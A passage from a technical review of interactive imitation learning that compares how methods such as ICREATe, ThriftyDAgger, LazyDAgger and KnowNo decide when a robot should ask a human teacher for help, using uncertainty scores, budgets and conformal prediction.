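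None of the ICREATe experiments varies either threshold. They compare versions with and without each kind of alert, so they can show whether an alert helps at one unstated setting, but not how quickly the benefit would disappear if the learner asked more or less often.

### Simulated teachers who are wrong 40% of the time

For most of their comparisons, Celemin and Kober replaced the human with a program that knew a good policy but gave wrong feedback 40% of the time. The program answered the learner's alerts and gave less unprompted feedback to compensate, so the total amount of feedback was roughly the same with and without alerts. The comparison therefore mainly shows the effect of where the feedback goes.

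One of the tasks was CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, with a maximum score of 200. Early in training, nearly every situation was new, so most alerts were epistemic. These declined as the learner gathered data. The aleatoric score began at zero because there was no feedback to conflict. The share of situations above the aleatoric threshold rose as wrong answers accumulated alongside right ones, then fell as the alerts brought in more feedback. It fell further if the teacher made no mistakes when answering aleatoric alerts.

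The final scores were as follows, with a dash where the article gives no result.

| Feedback from the teacher | No alerts | Epistemic alerts only | Both kinds of alert | Both, with no errors in answers to aleatoric alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and punishments | 24.4 | 82.7 | 98.2 | 169.5 |
| Corrections | – | 107.6 | 129.3 | 198.2 |
| Corrections, with silence as approval | – | – | 188.7 | 196.5 |
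| Corrections, rewards and punishments | – | – | 122.9 | 193.9 |
| Corrections, rewards and punishments, with silence as approval | – | – | 193.0 | 199.5 |

Epistemic alerts more than tripled the score of a learner that had only rewards and punishments. Adding aleatoric alerts gave a smaller improvement if the teacher remained just as error-prone, raising the score of a learner with corrections from 107.6 to 129.3. If the teacher answered those alerts perfectly, the score rose to 198.2. Celemin and Kober tested perfect answers because an alert might make a person concentrate, and they expect real teachers to fall between these two cases. About a quarter of the gain from 107.6 to 198.2 came from asking again, and the rest from the assumption that people answer better after an alert.

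Counting silence as approval made the biggest difference when the answers remained noisy, raising the score of the learner with all kinds of feedback from 122.9 to 193.0.

In three Atari games, aleatoric alerts also helped learners with corrections even when the teacher's answers were no more accurate. The score rose from 4.8 to 12.5 in Pong and from 79 to 85 in the driving game Enduro. In Skiing, where scores are negative and closer to zero is better, it went from −9,540 to −8,609. More than three quarters of the possible gain in Pong and Skiing came without more accurate answers, compared with 40% in Enduro. The tables do not report variation between runs, but one result suggests that it was not negligible. With silence as approval, the Pong learner scored 16.4 when any answer could be wrong and only 15.2 when the answers to aleatoric alerts were perfect.

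Celemin and Kober also tried the method on a real robot arm with an expert teacher. The arm learned to intercept a moving object in about 20 minutes, but they did not compare different kinds of alert in these trials.

### Fourteen people teaching a skier

The user study had 14 participants aged 24 to 55, none with a technical background in robotics or machine learning. They played Skiing for five minutes, then taught it to five versions of the learner in random order, spending ten minutes on each. They gave feedback with a keyboard, and a smiley appeared in a dark window beside the game whenever the learner sent an alert. After each version, they filled in standard questionnaires about workload and user experience.

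| Average result | No alerts | Epistemic alerts | Aleatoric alerts | Both | Both, with silence as approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (0 to 100) | 68.2 | 58.9 | 44.6 | 42.5 | 41.4 |
| Frustration (0 to 100) | 42.9 | 35.0 | 29.3 | 25.7 | 25.4 |
| Satisfaction (−2 to 2) | 0.43 | 0.66 | 1.05 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Feedback count | 14,473 | 13,196 | 12,049 | 10,432 | 9,240 |
| Final game score | −15,387 | −10,872 | −8,554 | −7,752 | −7,034 |

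The alerts lowered the workload that participants reported, even though they interrupted the teaching. A teacher who gets alerts can relax a little between smileys instead of watching constantly for mistakes. The feedback count also fell by 36%, from 14,473 in ten minutes, when the learner used both kinds of alert and treated silence as approval. The learner still skied better. The starting count is about 24 per second, so it must include every time step on which someone held down a key.

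Faster learning may explain some of the reduction in workload, because a learner that improves faster makes fewer mistakes for the teacher to correct. This would lower mental demand even if the smiley had no effect on the teacher's attention. The study cannot separate the two effects, because the versions with better final scores also had the lower workloads.

Participants were slightly less satisfied with both kinds of alert than with aleatoric alerts alone, and Celemin and Kober report that participants found the combination a little more irritating. This may be because the epistemic alerts come mostly at the start, when teachers are already watching closely and learn little from them. But the combination gave a better final score with less feedback, so alerts that slightly annoy the teacher may still improve the learner. The difference in satisfaction is only 0.28 points on a four-point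 range among 14 people, and the article reports averages but not how much individual ratings varied.

The article also doesn't report how often the smiley appeared, so readers can't tell whether the combination was irritating because it produced more alerts, or whether a higher epistemic threshold would have removed the irritation and kept the better score.

### Is it worth asking about noise?

In active learning theory, aleatoric uncertainty is a poor reason to ask for a label, since more data will not reduce it. Nguyen, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *How to measure uncertainty in uncertainty sampling for active learning*, tested this on ten two-class datasets. The learner began with labels for 10% of the examples and repeatedly chose which others to have labelled. They averaged the results over 1,000 runs per dataset.

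With a classifier that relies on nearby labelled examples, choosing examples by epistemic uncertainty worked best, and choosing them by aleatoric uncertainty was worse than choosing at random. Decision trees gave similar results. With logistic regression, which separates the classes with a single straight boundary, the type of uncertainty made little difference. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the boundary settles early, after which every method selects the same examples close to it.

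Unlike in ICREATe, the learner in these experiments could ask about each example only once, so it could not correct a wrong label by asking again. Celemin and Kober's case for aleatoric alerts depends on asking repeatedly. They suppose that the teacher is wrong 40% of the time, which leaves bad feedback in 40% of situations. The learner asks again in those situations and gets the right answer 60% of the time, so only 40% × 40% = 16% of situations remain biased towards the wrong action.

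This calculation is too optimistic. It assumes that the learner can pick out the situations with wrong answers, but a single wrong answer contradicts nothing and so causes no aleatoric alert. It also lets the second answer override the first, when one right and one wrong answer actually make a tie. A more realistic model is a majority vote among independent answers that are each right 60% of the time. The vote is right in three cases out of three, or in two out of three:

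0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.

With five answers per situation, the majority is right 68% of the time. Reducing its error rate to 16% takes about 25 answers.

Repetition works better when there are more actions to choose from, because mistakes then tend to fall on different wrong actions. The table below compares two possible actions with five, assuming that errors are spread evenly over the wrong actions and that the learner breaks ties at random.

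| Answers per situation | Chance of learning the right action, two actions | Chance of learning the right action, five actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

A neural network also generalizes between similar situations, so correct answers about one can help outweigh mistakes about others. This may be why aleatoric alerts helped in CartPole, even though it has only two actions.

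At the earlier figures of 20 minutes per error and 1 minute per query, going from one answer to three takes 2 more minutes and, with two actions to choose from, raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.648. The higher accuracy saves an average of 0.96 minutes each time the situation comes up again, so the extra answers save time overall only if it comes up at least three more times. They are clearly worth having in a game that visits similar positions thousands of times.

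All of this depends on the mistakes being independent. The simulated teachers made theirs at random, but a person who misunderstands the task gives the same wrong answer each time. The answers then agree, so the aleatoric score stays low and the learner has no reason to ask again.

### When several answers are right

Answers can also conflict when none of them is wrong, as when Chernova's teacher sometimes sent the robot round one side of a post and sometimes round the other. If the teacher often presses the wrong key, more answers help identify the right action, but when both routes are acceptable, more answers only confirm that the teacher uses both.

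*Active Imitation Learning from Multiple Non-Deterministic Teachers* (Nguyen and Daumé, 2020) shows that a learner with a threshold on this kind of uncertainty can keep asking forever. In one test, the learner had to cross a five-by-five grid from one corner to the opposite one, moving only right or down. Every route reaches the goal in eight steps, so the best policy is never to ask. Learners that queried based on uncertainty still asked when the teachers varied their choices.

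In the second test, a learner followed written directions through photographs of real buildings. Nguyen and Daumé tuned each method with a teacher who always gave the same answer, then switched to one who picked at random among reasonable directions. When the learner asked for help whenever its total uncertainty about the teacher's choice passed a threshold, the switch raised its query rate from 27% to 39%, while its success rate barely changed, from 29.6% to 29.8%.

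The paper's own method predicts progress instead. The teacher reports the distance to the goal with each answer, and the learner asks only if it does not expect to get substantially closer without help. Its query rate rose only from 28% to 30%, and its success rate was about 35% with both teachers. The method works because the learner can tell from progress towards the goal that both directions are acceptable, which it cannot tell from the uncertainty score alone. In many tasks, however, the teacher may not be able to give an accurate distance.

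ICREATe partly remedies this by counting the teacher's silence as approval. Suppose the learner's record at the post contains five answers of "left" and five of "right", so its aleatoric score is 0.5. The learner goes left ten times, showing the alert each time, and the teacher sees no reason to object. The record now has 15 answers of "left" and five of "right", the score has fallen to 0.25, and the alerts may stop. The learner has settled on one acceptable action. But if the teacher feels obliged to answer every alert and keeps alternating between "left" and "right", the alerts can continue.

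The smiley looks the same for both scores, so the teacher can't tell whether the learner lacks knowledge or has received conflicting instructions. A more informative alert could show the two earlier answers and ask whether both are acceptable, so that the teacher could resolve real ambiguity with one reply. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) make a related point about chatbots in *Position*. A user's vague question creates uncertainty that seems irreducible if the chatbot can only answer, but the chatbot can reduce it by asking what the user meant.

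### Can the two uncertainties be measured apart?

Separate thresholds are useful only if the two scores respond to different things. Kirchhof and colleagues doubt that they do in practice, and point out that researchers do not agree on the definitions. Suppose a learner has narrowed the possibilities down to two models, one that predicts yes with certainty and one that predicts no with certainty. The epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it is measured by how much the models disagree, but close to its minimum if it is measured by how many models are still plausible, because only two remain.

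They also cite experiments on a range of methods in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999. At the top of that range, the two scores rank situations almost identically. Two thresholds on such scores would act like a single threshold, and the teacher would learn very little from the learner's reason for asking.

Later evidence is more favourable to ensembles. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, combined real input data with artificial outputs from known functions and known noise, so they could calculate the true uncertainties and compare 17 methods with them. For an ensemble of neural networks, the two uncertainty estimates had a correlation of 0.36. The true uncertainties had an average correlation of 0.42, so accurate estimates should also be correlated.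 The tests covered only predicting numbers, whereas ICREATe's learner chooses between actions.

Uncertainty scores can be distinct from each other and still be inaccurate. Across the 17 methods, the correlation with the true values ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. The epistemic estimates correlated better with the spread of plausible answers than with the model's expected error, because they missed errors caused by the model's bias. An overly simple policy can therefore be wrong even when its ensemble variance is low.

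Wizgall and colleagues also trained the methods on white wines and checked whether epistemic uncertainty rose for red ones. The ensemble gave a randomly chosen red wine a higher score than a randomly chosen white one 97% of the time. When they compared only wines equally far from the training data, so that the reds stood out by unusual combinations of ordinary properties, the figure fell to 67%. This was the best result of any method, but a classifier trained to tell the two colours apart reached 95%. A robot with an ensemble may likewise react to a strange object but not to familiar objects in a strange arrangement.

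Other conditions can distort the epistemic score. According to *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026), it can vanish as networks get larger. Nguyen and Daumé found that their estimate of the score partly reflected disagreement between teachers. The estimate should fall during training, but it rose when they used few random samples and fell only with 50 or more.

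One way to keep the epistemic and aleatoric scores separate is to train different parts of the network on different information. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, use a design close to ICREATe's to classify texts such as restaurant reviews. Disagreement within an ensemble gives the epistemic score. A separate branch, trained on how much human annotators disagreed about each text, gives the aleatoric score. In a version with a small language model, the aleatoric score for restaurant reviews had a correlation of 0.74 with the annotators' uncertainty, compared with 0.36 for a similar ensemble without the separate branch. The epistemic score correlated more weakly with the model's errors, at 0.25.

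ICREATe's two scores are not fully separate. The ensemble and the mistake predictor share a layer, and the mistake predictor learns from the policy's failures, which can come from too little training as well as from contradictory teaching. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) keeps the parameters for the two scores apart and trains the epistemic score on prediction errors that more learning could fix. ICREATe trains the score it calls aleatoric partly on such errors. This does little harm in ICREATe, because both scores lead to the same alert.

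Confusing the two kinds of uncertainty would matter more in a system that responds differently to each score. Mukherjee and colleagues propose collecting more data where epistemic uncertainty is high, sending cases with high aleatoric uncertainty to a person, and declining to answer when both are high. In such a system, a learner that mistook its own lack of training for ambiguity would keep sending the teacher cases to review, when a batch of new demonstrations might have removed the need to ask.

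## ThriftyDAgger (2021): thresholds set from a budget of the teacher's time

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the teacher choose how often a robot may ask for help, then computes thresholds that should produce about that many requests. Confidence-Based Autonomy and ICREATe instead start from a level of uncertainty, and the teacher finds out later how many queries it produces. Earlier methods in the DAgger family either needed a person to watch the robot constantly or left someone to tune the thresholds by hand.

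### HG-DAgger: the teacher watches and decides

HG-DAgger (Human-Gated DAgger) has no query threshold during training. The teacher watches the learner, takes control when it gets into trouble, steers it back to safety and returns control. The learner trains on the teacher's actions during these recoveries. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) gives the teacher uninterrupted control because people rely on feedback from the machine they are steering. In the original DAgger, the teacher's steering may move the car only some of the time or not at all, which can feel like a lag in the controls and make the teacher steer worse.

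The method also produces a threshold for use after training. The learner is an ensemble, and each time the teacher takes over, the system records how much its members disagreed. The threshold is the average of the last quarter of these records, when the learner was most like the finished one. Kelly and colleagues tested the threshold on a simulated car weaving between stationary cars. The car had about one collision per 1,650 metres when it started in situations below the threshold, and one per 133 metres when it started above it. Tripling the threshold made dangerous parts of the road count as safe, and cutting it to a third made safe parts count as dangerous.

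This threshold reflects a person's judgement of danger, but it is an average, so it has the same weakness as the confidence thresholds in Confidence-Based Autonomy. HG-DAgger also requires someone to watch every robot throughout training, even when nothing goes wrong.

### SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger: predicting disagreement

SafeDAgger removes the need for the teacher to watch the learner. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) added a second network that predicts, without consulting the teacher, whether the learner's steering would differ from the teacher's by more than a set limit. If the network predicts that it would, the teacher drives. Steering ran from −1 to 1, and they set the limit at 0.05 so that roughly 20% of the initial examples would count as unsafe.

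The learner drove in a racing simulator, and its teacher was a program. After three rounds of training, the learner drove the test tracks perfectly. The teacher did a smaller share of the driving each round, even though the threshold stayed the same, because the learner disagreed with the teacher less often.

*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) addresses the time lost to *context switches*, which are changes in who is in control. A switch takes time because the teacher has to stop other work, get to the controls and understand what is going on. In the paper's example, the teacher performs 20 actions in total. Each intervention needs two switches, one to the teacher and one back. If a switch takes as long as five actions, ten interventions of two actions each take 20 × 5 + 20 = 120 units of time, while two interventions of ten actions each take 4 × 5 + 20 = 40.

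SafeDAgger switches between learner and teacher often because it uses the same error-prone prediction to decide when to ask and when to take control back. Once the teacher is driving, the system can compare the teacher's action with the one the learner would have chosen. LazyDAgger uses this difference to decide when the learner resumes, and can require the difference to fall below a second, lower threshold first. A thermostat has a similar gap between its "on" and "off" temperatures so that the heating doesn't start and stop every few seconds.

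In ten trials of folding fabric with a real robot, LazyDAgger succeeded eight times with 21 context switches, and SafeDAgger succeeded twice with 53. LazyDAgger's two thresholds had the same value in this experiment, so the improvement seems to come from using the teacher's real actions, not from a gap between the thresholds.

Neither method has a good way to set its thresholds. Hoque and colleagues started with SafeDAgger's 20% rule, raised the threshold for asking, then lowered the one for handing back. They had to rerun the experiment after every change, and they point out that this tuning burdens the teacher. *TubeDAgger* (2025) also searched for suitable thresholds in each of its simulated environments. For LazyDAgger on a running robot, it reports 536 interventions with a standard deviation of 357, so the workload was hard to predict.

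### Novelty and risk

ThriftyDAgger asks for help when either of two scores is too high. One of them, *novelty*, measures how unfamiliar a situation is. Like the epistemic score in ICREATe, it is the variance of an ensemble's outputs, here with five networks. Each action consists of several numbers, such as how far to move in each direction, so the algorithm averages their variances.

*Risk* is one minus the estimated chance that the robot will complete the task from its current situation. A separate network learns to estimate this chance from past attempts. Its training target is 1 when the robot has reached the goal; otherwise, it is nearly equal to the network's estimate for the next situation. Over many updates, high estimates spread back from the goal to the steps that led to it, while estimates for steps that tend to end in failure stay low.

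The second score, risk, is included because familiar situations can still be difficult. Suppose a robot has to put a ring over a peg. It may have seen the ring touching the peg many times, so its five networks agree on what to do and novelty is low. But the ring often gets stuck, so risk is high. Hoque and colleagues argue that predicted disagreement with the teacher would be a poorer guide, because a large difference between two actions may not matter when the gripper is moving through empty space, while a small one can ruin a grasp.

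The risk score can therefore catch some of the confident mistakes that got past both thresholds in Confidence-Based Autonomy. It needs information from outside the policy, because something has to tell the system whether each attempt reached the goal. The score is also reliable only near situations the robot has already tried, so a novel situation triggers a query whatever its risk score.

### From a budget to a threshold

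The teacher's burden in one attempt at the task is

burden = *C* × (*L* + *I*),

where *C* is the number of interventions, *L* is the time lost in switching to the teacher and back, and *I* is the average length of an intervention. Limiting this total directly is difficult, so ThriftyDAgger limits *C* alone. The teacher specifies a budget, the share of time steps on which the robot may ask for an intervention. If switching takes much longer than the intervention itself, a limit on the number of interventions is close to a limit on the burden.

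The algorithm turns the budget into a threshold by taking a *quantile* of the scores of situations the robot has already visited. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the scores fall. For a budget of 1%, the algorithm uses the 99% quantile, so about 1% of past scores are higher. It does this separately for novelty and risk, and recalculates both thresholds after every attempt.

Here is the calculation for ten invented situations and a budget of 20%:

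| Situation | Novelty | Risk | Does the robot ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.20 | no |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.35 | no |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | yes, novel |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | no |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.85 | yes, risky |
| 6 | 0.26 | 0.45 | no |
| 7 | 0.08 | 0.15 | no |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.25 | yes, novel |
| 9 | 0.15 | 0.70 | yes, risky |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.50 | no |

From lowest to highest, the novelty scores are 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.09, 0.12, 0.15, 0.19, 0.26, 0.41 and 0.60. Setting the threshold at the eighth score, 0.26, leaves two of the ten above it. The same method gives a risk threshold of 0.50, which two situations also exceed. Each threshold on its own keeps to the 20% budget, but no situation exceeds both, so the robot asks in four cases out of ten.

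Two thresholds at the same quantile can therefore use up to twice the budget. With a 1% budget, the system would query the teacher on 1% of steps if both thresholds always flagged the same situations, and on 1.99% if the two scores were independent. Giving each threshold half the budget would keep the total within the limit, at least on past data.

In the ring-and-peg experiment, with a 1% budget, Hoque and colleagues report that 1.15% of steps led to a switch for novelty and 0.79% to a switch for risk. They describe both rates as approximately within the budget, but the sum is 1.94%. The robot made 84 requests in the 5,847 steps it controlled, or 1.4%, which is consistent with some steps exceeding both thresholds.

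Setting a threshold at a quantile of past scores also doesn't guarantee that the same share of future scores will cross it. In a block-stacking task with the same 1% budget, the teacher had to intervene 153 times in 5,804 robot-controlled steps, or 2.6% of them. That is more than the two thresholds together could have produced if the new situations had scored like the old ones.

### Handing control back

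The conditions for returning control to the robot are stricter than those for asking the teacher. The teacher's and robot's actions must differ by less than their average difference in situations the teacher has handled, and the risk must be below the median of past scores. With a 1% budget, the robot asks when its risk is in the top 1% of past scores and resumes only when its risk is in the lower half.

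Suppose the risk over seven steps is 0.48, 0.53, 0.49, 0.52, 0.47, 0.38 and 0.31. If the table's threshold of 0.50 is used both for taking over and for handing back control, the teacher intervenes twice, at the second and fourth steps, for one step each time. If the teacher instead keeps control until the risk falls below the table's median of 0.325, there is one intervention of five steps.

If switching there and back takes the time of ten steps, the burden falls from 2 × (10 + 1) = 22 to 1 × (10 + 5) = 15. If it takes the time of only two steps, the burden rises from 6 to 7. Longer interventions reduce the teacher's burden only when switching is slow, though they also give the robot a complete demonstration of how to recover.

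### The ring and the peg

The main experiment used a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a ring and put it over a peg. Each method started with 30 demonstrations and then trained for 10,000 steps, during which a person intervened using a keyboard. The teacher's step totals below exclude the initial demonstrations.

| | ThriftyDAgger | HG-DAgger | LazyDAgger | SafeDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
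| Successes alone, after training | 73 of 100 | 57 of 100 | 48 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
| Successes with the teacher on call | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Teacher's actions per successful training attempt | 43.6 | 20.3 | 13.2 | 19.8 |
| Interventions in all of training | 84 | 124 | 82 | 334 |
| Teacher's steps in all of training | 4,153 | 1,705 | 996 | 1,540 |

ThriftyDAgger trained the best robot, but the teacher was in control for 42% of the training steps. The 1% budget covers how often the robot asks for help but not how long the teacher then stays in control, which averaged 49 steps per intervention. ThriftyDAgger needed 250 fewer interventions than SafeDAgger but 2,613 more steps of the teacher's work, so it reduced the total burden only if switching to the teacher and back took longer than about ten steps. It was more work than LazyDAgger however long switching took,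 because it needed slightly more interventions and four times as many steps.

Some of ThriftyDAgger's advantage may therefore come from extra teaching. Extra teaching can't explain all of it, because a version without the novelty score received 2,555 steps of teaching and succeeded only 49 times, about as often as LazyDAgger, which received 996 steps. A version without the risk score also succeeded 49 times. ThriftyDAgger's lead over HG-DAgger is less certain. In block stacking, HG-DAgger succeeded 56 times out of 100 and ThriftyDAgger 52. On a real surgical robot threading a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded 12 times out of 15 and HG-DAgger 10.

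### Three robots and a card game

The budget is meant for teachers who have other things to do, so Hoque and colleagues tested the method with people who had a second task. Ten people aged 18 to 37 each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task. With the three methods in which the robot asks for help, participants played a memory game, finding pairs of matching cards, until a chime signalled that a robot needed them. If several robots needed help, the robots waited in a queue. With HG-DAgger, participants watched all three robots instead of playing the game. Each session lasted 350 time steps.

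| Average per session | ThriftyDAgger | HG-DAgger | LazyDAgger | SafeDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 7.9 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 22.1 |
| Teacher's actions | 179 | 198 | 220 | 234 |
| Tasks the robots completed | 9.2 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Pairs of cards found | 33.0 | – | 20.9 | 17.7 |
| Robots' average idle time (steps) | 25.8 | – | 37.1 | 38.4 |
| Seconds spent controlling a robot | 365 | 533 | 415 | 448 |

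With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80% more tasks and participants found 58% more pairs than with the next best method. In a survey, participants rated ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger about equally for mental demand and frustration, and both better than HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. They found it hard to keep track of three robots with HG-DAgger. SafeDAgger frustrated them because the robots kept interrupting the game, often for help in very similar situations.

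There were 7.9 requests in about 793 steps of autonomous robot control, or 1%, which was close to the budget. But the participants controlled a robot in about half of the time steps, so a budget of 1% can take far more than 1% of the teacher's time.

The study compares complete methods, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from setting thresholds by budget. SafeDAgger used a threshold that marked about 20% of situations as unsafe, and would have interrupted people less with a higher one. The main experiments all used a 1% budget. Hoque and colleagues leave the effect of other budgets to future work, so a teacher has little evidence on how a budget of 0.5% or 3% would affect the robot's performance.

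### Should a good learner ask as often as a poor one?

With a quantile threshold, whether the robot asks in a situation depends only on how that situation's risk score ranks against the others. If training halved every risk score in the ten-situation table, the threshold would fall from 0.50 to 0.25 and the robot would still ask in situations 5 and 9. It would ask just as often even though it had become much safer.

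A fixed query budget can be wasteful or dangerous, depending on the learner. Suppose each query covers a single decision and the budget is 1% of decisions. A learner that is wrong on 20% of decisions can catch at most one error in 20. If it improves until it is wrong on only 0.1%, at least nine out of ten queries are needless. SafeDAgger avoids this problem because its threshold is a fixed amount of disagreement, which the learner exceeds less often as it improves.

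*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* makes this objection to methods with a preset intervention rate. Its method, AIM, trains a score to be high where the learner's action differs from the teacher's recorded action and low where they match. On a simulated road with traffic cones and a roadblock, AIM asked for help only near the obstacles after 2,000 training steps, while ThriftyDAgger also asked on straight stretches it had often driven.

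In a larger driving test with a limit of 2,000 steps of expert involvement, AIM's learner succeeded on 82% of routes, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger. The experts supplied a similar share of the training data for both, 24% for AIM and 21% for ThriftyDAgger, so AIM's advantage came from asking in better places. In a simple maze of four rooms, AIM succeeded more often than ThriftyDAgger (63% against 42%) and took a smaller share of its training data from the expert (9% against 27%). The experts in these tests were trained networks, so the results don't show how people would cope. AIM still sets its threshold at a quantile, the top 5% of its learned scores.

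Hoque and colleagues suggest that the budget could vary over time, for example by being higher in training than in deployment, or lower at night when fewer people are available. *EAPO* (2025), a method for training a model that can consult an expert as it reasons, has a schedule of this kind. At training step *s*, the model receives the expert's response with probability 1/*s*, so the chance falls to 10% at the tenth step and 1% at the hundredth.

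A schedule works only if the learner improves as quickly as the person who wrote it expected. If training stalls at step 100, the schedule has already cut the expert's help to almost nothing. ASkDAgger, a method from 2025, adjusts the threshold to track the share of failures it catches.

Another solution is to take the quantile over only the highest score from each successful run. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets its initial threshold this way. This limits the share of successful runs in which the robot asks needlessly, but lets the total share of runs with requests vary with how often the robot would fail. Suppose the robot asks in 5% of successful runs and 90% of runs that would fail. It then asks in 47.5% of all runs if it would fail half the time, and in 6.7% if it would fail 2% of the time.

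### Budgets and fleets in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies often fix the total amount of teaching instead of the rate of requests. This accounts for the length of interventions, which ThriftyDAgger's budget leaves out. It also makes comparisons fairer, because every method receives the same amount of teaching.

When the number of expert actions is fixed, a needless query uses up teaching that could have gone to a real failure. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) gives each method the same number of expert actions per round. Its robot asks for help when a general-purpose model estimates from camera images that progress on the task has dropped sharply or stalled. The paper compares this method with ThriftyDAgger on four real tasks, in which a person took over for the rest of the attempt after each request.

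ThriftyDAgger often asked during attempts that were going well. After two rounds of training, its success rate at stacking blocks had fallen from 65% to 55%, while Reward-DAgger's had risen from 65% to 80%. ThriftyDAgger did better on one task, moving bread from a toaster to a bowl, by 50% to 45%, but with 20 attempts per test that is a difference of one attempt. Reward-DAgger can also be slow to ask, because a robot that keeps missing its grasp must fail for several seconds before the estimate counts as stalled. Li and colleagues accept that this delay limits the method's use where failures are dangerous or hard to undo.

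The timing of a request also affects how much the robot learns from a fixed amount of teaching. If the teacher takes over too early, much of the demonstration shows things the robot can already do, and if too late, it misses part of what the robot needs to learn. Zhao and colleagues therefore adjust the threshold after each intervention. They lower it if the teacher begins by undoing the robot's last movement, because the request came too late. They raise it if the teacher had nothing to undo and the robot would have done much the same as the teacher. With the same number of actions from the teacher, robots trained this way succeeded more often than those trained with the alternatives in most of the settings they tested.

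The gap between requests and time matters more when one teacher oversees a fleet. In the card-game study, each robot took up about 60 of the teacher's 350 time steps. Six such robots would need more time than the teacher has, even if their requests never overlapped and switching between robots took no time. Each robot's budget therefore has to shrink as the fleet grows, or the robots will spend more time waiting.

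*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) shares several operators among several robots. A robot that detects a likely failure joins a queue, and the system assigns the earliest request to an idle operator. The threshold is a percentile of the scores from successful runs, and the system changes the percentile after missed failures and false alarms. On four real tasks, the detector's accuracy averaged nearly 95%, with failed and successful runs weighted equally. Yu and colleagues also measure false alarms step by step, since frequent ones would hold up the whole fleet. Over several rounds of training, the intervention rate fell more than twice as much as with earlier methods that needed constant supervision.

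*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) replaces the fixed rule for asking with a policy trained to decide when to alert a human teammate. In simulations based on how experts and novices had intervened, robots with this policy explored a larger area and made more progress per alert than robots that used a threshold to decide when to ask.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of learning across 96 robots, includes a version of HG-DAgger that still requires constant watching. Human operators monitor multiple robots and take over when needed. This version discards the start of each intervention because people hesitate or move the controls abruptly just after taking over. A context switch can therefore waste training data as well as the teacher's time, and many short interventions would waste more data than a few long ones.

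## ConformalDAgger (2025): uncertainty recalibrated by the teacher's answers

ThriftyDAgger's quantile thresholds roughly control how often a robot asks for help, but not how often it is wrong. *Conformal prediction* takes a quantile of past errors instead of past uncertainty scores. It replaces a single guess with a range or short list of answers just big enough to contain the right one at a rate the user chooses. ConformalDAgger uses the teacher's answers to keep adjusting the range while the robot works, and the robot asks for help when the range gets too wide.

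### How conformal prediction works

Suppose a robot predicts where its teacher would move the gripper. In nine test cases, its predictions were off by 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 2.0 and 3.1 cm. The user wants a range that contains the teacher's choice 80% of the time. The method adds one to the number of cases and multiplies by 80%, which gives 10 × 0.8 = 8, so it takes the eighth smallest error, 2.0 cm. In the next case, the robot's range is its prediction plus or minus 2.0 cm.

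If the tenth error, still unknown, comes from the same source as the other nine, it is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. It therefore has an 8/10 chance of being among the eight smallest of the ten, and in that case it is at most 2.0 cm.

This argument works however bad the robot's predictions are, because a worse robot gets a wider range. But it needs the ten cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning their order carries no information. If the teacher changes habits after the ninth case, the tenth error is likely to be large and the 80% figure no longer holds.

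The range's *coverage* is the share of cases in which it contains the right answer. A *miss* is a case in which the right answer falls outside the range. A miss differs from a missed error because the robot may have asked for help anyway.

### KnowNo: asking unless one option survives

KnowNo, introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), was the first well-known use of this method in robots that ask for help. It used a language model to plan a robot's actions from everyday instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave". If the counter has both a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on it, the instruction is ambiguous, and choosing the metal one could start a fire.

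The language model writes four possible next actions, and the system adds a fifth option for anything not on the list. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and its probability for each option's letter serves as its confidence in that option. For calibration, people label the right option in a few hundred examples. Each example's error score is one minus the model's confidence in the right option, and a quantile of these scores gives a cutoff.

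Suppose the robot keeps every option that its model gives a confidence of at least 15%. If the model gives 52% to the plastic bowl and 40% to the metal one, the robot keeps both and asks which to use. If the model gives 94% to the plastic bowl, the robot keeps only that option and goes ahead without asking.

In a longer task, the robot's actions affect what it sees next, so its decisions are not exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks, scoring each one by the step at which the model was least confident in the right option.

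### What KnowNo's guarantee covers

The guarantee is that, with 400 calibration examples, there is a 99% chance of drawing a set for which the robot completes at least the user's chosen share of new tasks with the person's help. Labelling the examples took about 1.5 hours for tasks with one decision and 4 hours for longer ones, so the teacher does some of the work before the robot asks anything.

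New tasks must come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks, and the person must pick the right option whenever the robot offers it. The text given to the language model must describe the objects correctly. The robot must also be able to carry out the action it chooses.

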